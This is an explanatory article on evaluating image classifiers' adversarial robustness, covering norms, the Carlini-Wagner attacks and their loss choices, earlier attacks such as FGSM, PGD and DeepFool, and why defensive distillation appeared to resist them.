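# The Carlini-Wagner Attack and the Difference-of-Logits-Ratio Loss in Robustness Evaluation

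## What an attack measures when it tests a classifier

Researchers use the Carlini-Wagner attack and the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a machine-learning classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented the attack as a search for the smallest change that makes an image classifier err. The DLR loss, introduced in 2020, is the objective in one of the main components of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers run against a model to score its robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack for its scores.

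Researchers attack their own classifiers because ordinary testing misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, for which a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. An attacker who searches for the failure can find it much sooner. If a capable attacker tries hard and finds nothing, that is decent evidence that random trials won't turn up a failure either. But it is hard to know whether the attacker was capable. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe that most published defences were broken soon after publication, because their evaluations were wrong or incomplete.

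### Logits, probabilities and loss

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of n pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z, with z_y for the correct class y. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. A final step, the softmax function, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

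People treat p_i as the probability that the image belongs to class i. Softmax turns logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. It keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

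Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that almost imperceptible changes to a correctly classified image can make a neural network mislabel it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, measured by the typical change per pixel, reduced accuracy to 0%. Most later experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

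Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defence around them. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Assuming white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. It is also the safer test, because a model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker, but the converse is not true.

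### The size of a change

Almost all work in this area measures the size of a change to an image by a norm of the perturbation δ, the list of differences between the new image and the old one. For p of 1 or more, the formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δ_i|ᵖ)^(1/p), while ℓ0 and ℓ∞ are defined separately. Two changes to a greyscale image show how much the norms can differ.

| Norm | What it measures | 100 pixels, each shifted by 0.1 | One pixel turned from black to white |
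|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 100 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 10 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

The two changes are the same size in ℓ2, but in ℓ∞ the single white pixel is ten times as large as the other change. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a specified norm. Carlini and Wagner treat these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though none is a perfect measure. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded attackers a highly limited model of real threats. They still defend the model as a well-defined place to start, because a classifier that fails against these attackers will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

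### Two problems and the link between them

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to argmax_i z_i(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first condition requires a misclassification, and the second keeps x + δ a valid image. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one class t, so the first condition becomes argmax_i z_i(x + δ) = t. Running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the successful example closest to x is another way to perform an untargeted attack.

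A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε in advance and looks for any misclassification inside it. In practice the attacker maximises a loss L:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is an imperfect proxy for misclassification, which is the attacker's goal. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 0.3 to the correct class and 0.1 to each of seven others. Its prediction is correct, but the cross-entropy loss is 1.20. If there are only two classes and it assigns 0.45 to the correct one and 0.55 to the other, its prediction is wrong even though the loss is lower, at 0.80. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether an attack succeeds on the same model with the same perturbation budget.

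The two problems are closely linked. Let d(x) be the true minimum distance for an image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier already gets it wrong. An attacker with budget ε can break x exactly when d(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of test images whose distance exceeds ε:

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to draw the whole robustness curve, robust accuracy plotted against ε, from one run of a minimum-norm attack over the test set. The curve steps down at each distance the attack finds. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve and has to be run again for every other ε, but it takes less compute when only one ε matters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) favours the curve because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a model's full behaviour.

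Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for five images at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. At ε = 0.5 it succeeds on the first two, so robust accuracy is 60%. If a stronger attack finds a closer example for the third image, at 0.45 instead of 0.6, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 drops to 40%, though the model has not changed. The drop depends on ε, since both attacks give 80% at ε = 0.3 and 40% at ε = 0.7. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which here equals the average distance, falls from 0.68 to 0.65. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares attacks by this area, and a smaller area means a stronger attack.

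Every number in the example is an upper bound on robustness. A successful attack produces a misclassified image at some distance, which anyone can check, so the true minimum distance cannot be larger. But an attack that fails, or stops at 0.6, does not rule out closer adversarial images that it never tried. A curve drawn from the distances an attack finds therefore lies on or above the true curve. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Carlini and Wagner describe such proofs as sound but much harder to get. Without one, as Scionis and colleagues point out, high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. The second case includes gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attacker but adversarial examples still exist.

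Attacks are at least easy to rank on a given image, because the lower of two valid upper bounds is closer to the true value.

### The earlier attacks

Szegedy and colleagues stated the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form and attacked it with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and can keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The requirement that the label change is hard to optimise under directly, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), where L is now the loss for the target class t. A larger c gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small and less to reaching the target class. The attacker solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the closest image that the network classifies as t. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single minimum. A neural network's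 loss has many minima, so the method gives only an approximation, and it is slow.

The fast gradient sign method gives up precision for speed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a linear model, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign is the most damaging change possible within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, it shifts the model's output by εmn. Because this shift grows with the number of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a wrong answer. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a single step can land in the wrong place. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns the image to the allowed set after each one. For ℓ∞, this means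 clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

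In adversarial training, the trainer runs such an attack on the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimise the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. They use PGD to approximate that largest loss.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approaches the minimum-norm problem geometrically. For a linear two-class classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the other label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image, computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, and steps to the closest boundary. It repeats this with a new linear approximation until the label changes, usually within three rounds. The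 method does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, but in practice it found slightly smaller ones than L-BFGS and was much faster. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm and took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.4% and more than 50 seconds for L-BFGS.

### How loose the bound can be

Mądry and colleagues' results on a single CIFAR-10 network resemble the five-image example. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 intensity levels out of 255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Reporting only the first attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points, since the true figure may be lower than 45.8%.

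Weak attacks can also give the wrong direction for a change in robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on fast-gradient-sign examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the same one-step attack at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images it produced but showed no robustness to PGD. Because the networks were different, this doesn't directly refute the earlier figure, but it gives reason to doubt that 17.9% reflects robustness to other attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured one network's robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool as they trained it further on fast-gradient-sign examples. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an early loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

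It is harder to find out how far a good attack falls short, because this requires knowing the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found it for a very small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They used Reluplex, a tool that either proves no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one, and narrowed in on the minimum by binary search. They tested ten images with nine wrong labels each, starting from the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases the average distance fell from 0.042 to 0.038, a mean improvement of 11.6% per case, though the true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum that was not the global one, and random restarts did not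 help much. Starting with a small step towards the true solution did help, but an attacker cannot know that direction beforehand.

They then repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the proven minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2, so the defence had moved the nearest adversarial examples farther away. The distance found by the attack rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18, because the attack overstated the minimum by a similar proportion on both networks. This supports adversarial training on a tiny network, in the cases easy enough for Reluplex to finish. The result doesn't extend to a defence that interferes with the attack itself, because the attack's error could then be small on the undefended model and very large on the defended one.

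## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds a small perturbation

Carlini and Wagner designed three minimum-norm attacks, one each for ℓ2, ℓ0 and ℓ∞. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels, and the ℓ∞ attack keeps the ℓ2 attack's misclassification term but measures distance differently. All three are targeted, and t denotes the chosen class.

In a 2017 talk, Carlini and Wagner suggested using gradient descent to break neural networks, since it works very well for training them. Most of the attack's design is a way of rewriting the problem so that gradient descent can be applied to it.

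### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually. The requirement argmax_i z_i(x + δ) = t either holds or fails, and a small step usually leaves the label as it was, with no hint of which direction would bring t closer. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for a function f that is positive while the network gives some other answer, and zero or negative once it answers t. They then minimise the squared distance plus a multiple of f:

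minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

In the L-BFGS attack, c multiplied the distance. Here it multiplies f, so a larger c puts more weight on reaching the target class.

After testing seven candidates for f, they settled on a difference of logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The difference inside is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the attacker wants the second class, the difference is 3 − 1 = 2. It is 0 when t ties with the highest-scoring other class and negative when t has the highest logit.

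The constant κ sets how far the logit of t must exceed the largest other logit. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two are equal. From then on only the distance term has any effect, and it pulls the image back towards x. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the logit of t is 5 higher, which gives a more distant image that the network misclassifies with more confidence. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes κ as the margin between logits that an attack needs to succeed. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 to measure distances and raise it only to make adversarial examples that also fool a second network.

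In the untargeted version, f becomes max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, −κ), where y is the correct class. *Torchattacks* (2020), a collection of attacks for the PyTorch framework, includes both the targeted and untargeted versions. Removing the limit at −κ from the untargeted f and reversing its sign gives the CW loss, which other researchers later maximised with PGD.

### A linear example

Suppose the network is linear around x and the lead over t after a perturbation δ is 4 − a·δ, where a is a fixed vector of length 2. Moving a distance s in the direction of a reduces the lead by 2s, and no other direction reduces it faster. The boundary is therefore at distance 2, which is the true minimum. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

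s² + c·max(4 − 2s, 0)

While t is behind, the slope of this expression is 2s − 2c, which is zero at s = c. At c = 1 the solution has length 1, where the total is 3, compared with 4 at the boundary. The other class still leads by 2 at this solution, so the attack fails. At c = 2 the solution has length 2 and reaches the boundary. With any larger c, moving toward the boundary reduces the penalty more than it increases the distance term. The penalty is zero beyond the boundary, so the exact solution stays at length 2.

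Gradient descent approaches the exact solution in steps, and a large c can make it overshoot. With a step size of 0.05, the first step from x has length 0.1c, which is 0.2 when c = 2 but 10, or five times the distance to the boundary, when c = 100. In the linear example, the distance term then pulls the perturbation back along the same line. In a real network, the vector a varies with the input, so the search may return to a different, more distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner describe the early steps under a large c as overly greedy, because they move in whichever direction reduces f most easily, regardless of distance.

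The best choice is usually the smallest c that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1, it always succeeded but found images farther from the original. The smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best achieved by any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

The smallest c that works also depends on the scale of the logits. If every logit in the linear example doubles, the lead becomes 8 − 2a·δ. The boundary stays at distance 2, because doubling doesn't change the order of the logits, but the smallest c that works drops from 2 to 1. No single value suits every network, or even every image on one network, so the attack finds c by binary search, trying a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for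 another attack library, gives pseudocode for the procedure, which keeps the closest successful image found with any value of c.

Some people skip this search and run the attack with a fixed c. The CleverHans report mentions that this makes the attack faster, and *Torchattacks* lets the user set c. With c fixed at 1, the attack fails on the linear network but succeeds on the copy with doubled logits, though the two networks classify every image identically. A failed attack with a fixed c is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, since the defence may only have changed the scale of the logits.

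### Valid pixels, random starts and rounding

Carlini and Wagner considered three ways to keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

Projected gradient descent clips the pixels after each step. This can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image after the optimiser has computed its update. Clipped gradient descent lets the stored pixel values leave the valid range and clips them only when computing f. But if a stored value drifts well above 1, small changes to it no longer affect f, so the gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction, even when lowering the pixel would help.

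The third way, which they adopted, is a change of variables. The search runs over an unrestricted number w_i for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the result is a valid intensity. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, 0.5, and a w of 3 gives 0.998. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so implementations shrink the range slightly before converting the original image. Carlini and Wagner see the method as a smoothed form of clipping that avoids the flat spots. The slope still becomes small near the ends of the range. For a pixel of intensity v, it is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.02 at 0.99, so nearly white pixels change slowly.

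Carlini and Wagner minimise the whole expression with Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its past gradients. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took much longer.

Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, so the attack starts from several random points within a ball around x. The ball's radius is the distance from x to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner report that multiple starts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average, though restarts helped little in the later comparison with Reluplex.

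The last step is to round each pixel to the nearest whole number from 0 to 255, because image files store intensities that way while the search uses continuous values. If rounding undoes the misclassification, Carlini and Wagner search nearby whole-number images by changing one pixel at a time. Rounding was mostly not a problem for earlier attacks, which made larger changes. For example, a fast-gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations are much smaller. On ImageNet, the average untargeted one has an ℓ2 length of 0.32, equivalent to changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 colour values by one level each. All the success rates in the paper are for images after rounding.

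### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference by experiment. They combined seven candidates for f with the three ways of handling pixel limits and ran each combination on 1,000 random instances. For each instance they used 20 steps of binary search for c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. Adam usually needed fewer, coming within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. They report the MNIST figures and say the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

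The next table gives the average ℓ2 distance for randomly chosen target classes, with the success rate in brackets. A hinge is a function that drops to zero once the model predicts the target class t and stays at zero as long as it does. A soft hinge is a smooth version of it.

| Objective | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy loss for t | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
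| f2: hinge on the difference of probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: soft hinge on the difference of probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: shortfall of t's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5: loss on the logarithm of a probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6: hinge on the difference of logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
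| f7: soft hinge on the difference of logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Averages with success rates below 100% cover only the successes, so they are not comparable with the others. With the change of variables, f2 has a lower average than f6 (3.22 against 3.47), but it failed on more than half the instances, which were probably the harder ones. When the attacker had to reach the most difficult target class for each image, f2's success rate fell to 18%, and its average fell to 2.93 because fewer difficult cases counted towards it. On the same task, f6 still succeeded every time, and its average rose to 6.03.

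The table gives f1 and f5 in words because the paper's formulas for them break its own rule that f must be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. The printed f1 has the wrong sign, so minimising it would make the target less likely. The printed f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because p_t is at most 1. Carlini's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), repeats both formulas. In *Initial Query* (2024), a test question for language models on his website, he lists the seven equations and asks which are wrong. The errors leave some doubt about what f5 computed. If it was the logarithm of t's probability with a different constant added, it would have the same gradient as cross-entropy, and the formulas would not explain why it did better.

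Carlini and Wagner explain the weak results by how probabilities change on the path from x to an adversarial image. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target's logit rose almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. With two classes, if t is behind by 13.9 logits, its probability is about one in a million. Gaining one logit raises that to only about 2.5 in a million, while gaining the last logit before the boundary raises it from 0.27 to 0.5.

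This makes it impossible to choose a good c for f4. To move away from x, the attack needs a c larger than 1 divided by the gradient of f. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the time the attack reaches the boundary, so the attack moves greedily for most of the path. When they searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average for f4 was a million. A difference of logits has roughly the same slope along the whole path, so one c can balance the two terms.

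Carlini and Wagner's similar argument about cross-entropy doesn't hold, because the slope of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1. This is close to −1 when p_t is tiny, so cross-entropy has a strong gradient at the start. The results in the table are consistent with this, since cross-entropy succeeded every time while f4 failed on 29% to 45% of instances. The first version of the paper better explains the longer perturbations. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the search can gain by moving even farther from x, and a hinge removes this gain.

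Cross-entropy is the worst of the objectives that always succeed, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from f6 under the change of variables. The text of the paper also calls it the worst of all seven, but f2, f3 and f4 often find no perturbation. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which compares the losses behind three attacks on ImageNet, reports that cross-entropy optimises faster but over a more constrained space. In the Carlini-Wagner experiment, the choice between a hard and a soft hinge on logits hardly matters, with perturbation lengths of 3.47 and 3.53 respectively. The change of variables is not essential either, since projected descent with f6 gives a slightly shorter length of 3.41. The experiment gives strong grounds for avoiding raw probabilities but little basis for choosing among the leading objectives.

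### The ℓ0 attack

A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it step by step:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. For each free pixel, multiply the size of its change by the size of the gradient of f there, which estimates how much the pixel contributes to the misclassification.
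3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest product at its original value.
4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, and return the last success.

The gradient matters because a large change to a pixel can contribute little. A pixel that moved by 0.5 where the gradient is 0.02 contributes about 0.01, while one that moved by 0.1 where the gradient is 2 contributes about 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel. Choosing which pixels to freeze by the size of the change alone led to about 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

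Each round starts from the previous round's solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes little. The attack starts c at a very small value and doubles it until the ℓ2 attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit. Carlini's (2016) released program, *l0_attack.py*, saves more time by freezing several pixels per round and ending each descent at the first valid solution. It does not run if the network's output looks like probabilities instead of logits, unless the user overrides the check.

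The main earlier ℓ0 attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction. It starts with no pixels changed and adds pixels in pairs, each time picking the pair that most raises the target's score while lowering the others. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels is better because a complete adversarial example shows which pixels don't need to change, while JSMA has to predict which pixels will be useful.

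### The ℓ∞ attack

The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm is nonzero only at the largest entry. Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ and got very poor results. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces the first change but has no effect on the second, which can grow if that lowers f. After one step the changes may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the next step reverses them, so the search makes almost no progress.

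The solution is to penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.4, the changes to the two pixels exceed the threshold by 0.10 and 0.09, so the penalty pushes both down at once. The attack starts with τ = 1. Each time it finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops at the first threshold it can't meet. Reaching 0.013, the average distance on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. As in the ℓ0 attack, c starts low and doubles after each failure.

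### Results on undefended models

Carlini and Wagner compared these attacks with earlier ones on undefended networks. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, where their networks had accuracies of 99.5% and 80%, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3, an existing network, classified correctly. On the two smaller datasets, they tried every wrong class as the target and reported results for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest. They counted an attack as successful however large the change, so a 100% success rate alone does not measure robustness. The useful measure is the distance between the original and altered images, since an attacker allowed unlimited changes could replace the image with a real picture of the target class.

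The ℓ2 comparison is with DeepFool, which is untargeted, so the matching Carlini-Wagner figures are for the easiest target. The average distance fell from 2.11 with DeepFool to 1.36 with Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet. Changing the attack cut the measured robustness of the same CIFAR-10 network by a factor of five. Carlini notes that a network with 80% accuracy already misclassifies a fifth of the images, and these count as distance 0 in the easiest-target figures, which lowers the average for CIFAR-10.

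With random targets, the new ℓ0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. JSMA needed 56 and 58 when it used logits, and 45 and 110 when it used probabilities. On ImageNet, the new attack changed 410 pixels on average, while the paper lists a 0% success rate for JSMA. Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing every time without running it, because searching all pairs of values in an ImageNet image would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

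An attack that changes an image more than necessary can give a false impression of what a network responds to. In an earlier experiment, JSMA changed an all-black image until an MNIST network classified it as a chosen digit, and a person could clearly recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their attacks, none of the digits was recognisable, so the shapes JSMA produced weren't needed for the classification.

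The new attack has a much smaller advantage under ℓ∞. The table compares it with the fast gradient sign method and iterative gradient sign, an earlier method similar to PGD that takes many small steps from the original image. For both older attacks, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked. Success rates are 100% unless the table gives another figure.

| Dataset and target | Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
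|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 | none (0%) |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
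| ImageNet, least likely class | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | none (0%) |

Carlini and Wagner's attack finds much closer examples than iterative gradient sign only in the targeted ImageNet rows. The gain is greatest for the least likely class, where its average distance is a third of iterative gradient sign's. Iterative gradient sign has the smaller average distance for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks find closer examples for every norm and dataset. In the other MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows, the two averages differ by about 20% at most. The untargeted ImageNet row can't be used to rank the three attacks, because they all average 0.004, which is one intensity level out of 255, the smallest change an image file can store.

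The attacks are also slow. Carlini and Wagner estimate that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks for those norms, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. The ℓ0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA. They give no exact timings because only some of the programs ran many attacks in parallel, which alone can change the speed by a factor of 10 to 100. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image, which is manageable for a single image but a problem for a researcher with a test set of 10,000. Later minimum-norm attacks aimed to reduce the running time.

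Some researchers responded by testing fewer images. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which proposes a form of adversarial training, evaluates its networks with the ℓ∞ attack on only 100 images because the attack takes so much computation. For MNIST, it tries 8 values of c and 30 of τ, with up to 2,000 iterations for each pair, which makes up to 480,000 iterations per image. With 100 images, a measured robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest difference between two defences.

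## Defensive distillation, the defence the attack was built to test

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks specifically to test defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had proposed this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a way to train a network to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. In their tests, it stopped almost every attack and reduced accuracy only slightly.

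### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Ordinary distillation compresses a network. A large network labels the training images with its probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher T makes the probabilities more equal. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 at T = 1, but 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

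1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with a high T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same T and record its probabilities, the soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same T.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to help because they contain more information than ordinary labels. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the ordinary label is 7, while the teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Training on the teacher's label should make the network less likely to become overconfident. They also argued from the softmax formula that, for fixed logits, a higher T makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. T is set back to 1 when the network classifies new images, but they expected the weights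 to preserve the low sensitivity. They called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

They tested the defence with JSMA, the earlier ℓ0 attack, and let it change up to 112 input values. They made 900 attempts on each model, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for 100 images. The table gives JSMA's success rate at some of the temperatures they tried.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
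|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Test accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. The improvement seems to come from the temperature rather than the soft labels. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a single network at a high temperature without a teacher, then set T to 1. They report that this network matched full defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attacks on both datasets.

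Papernot and colleagues also estimated the smallest share of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST, which rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But JSMA stopped after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%. An average so close to that limit probably reflects failed attacks more than distant adversarial examples.

They acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but argued that the defence would not start an arms race. They reasoned that existing attacks were approximately optimal against any model and that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could adapt. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then added a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

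### Why the earlier attacks failed

The sensitivity argument depends on the logits staying fixed, but training changes them. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it can only make confident predictions by producing logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the ℓ1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

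When T returns to 1, the logits stay large. Suppose they are 300, 100 and 0. At T = 100 the probabilities are again 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, but at T = 1 the second is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the third is smaller still. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, which most neural-network software uses, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both probabilities to zero and the first to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p_y − 1 for the correct class's logit and p_i for every other logit, and these are now all zero. An attack that follows this gradient leaves the image unchanged.

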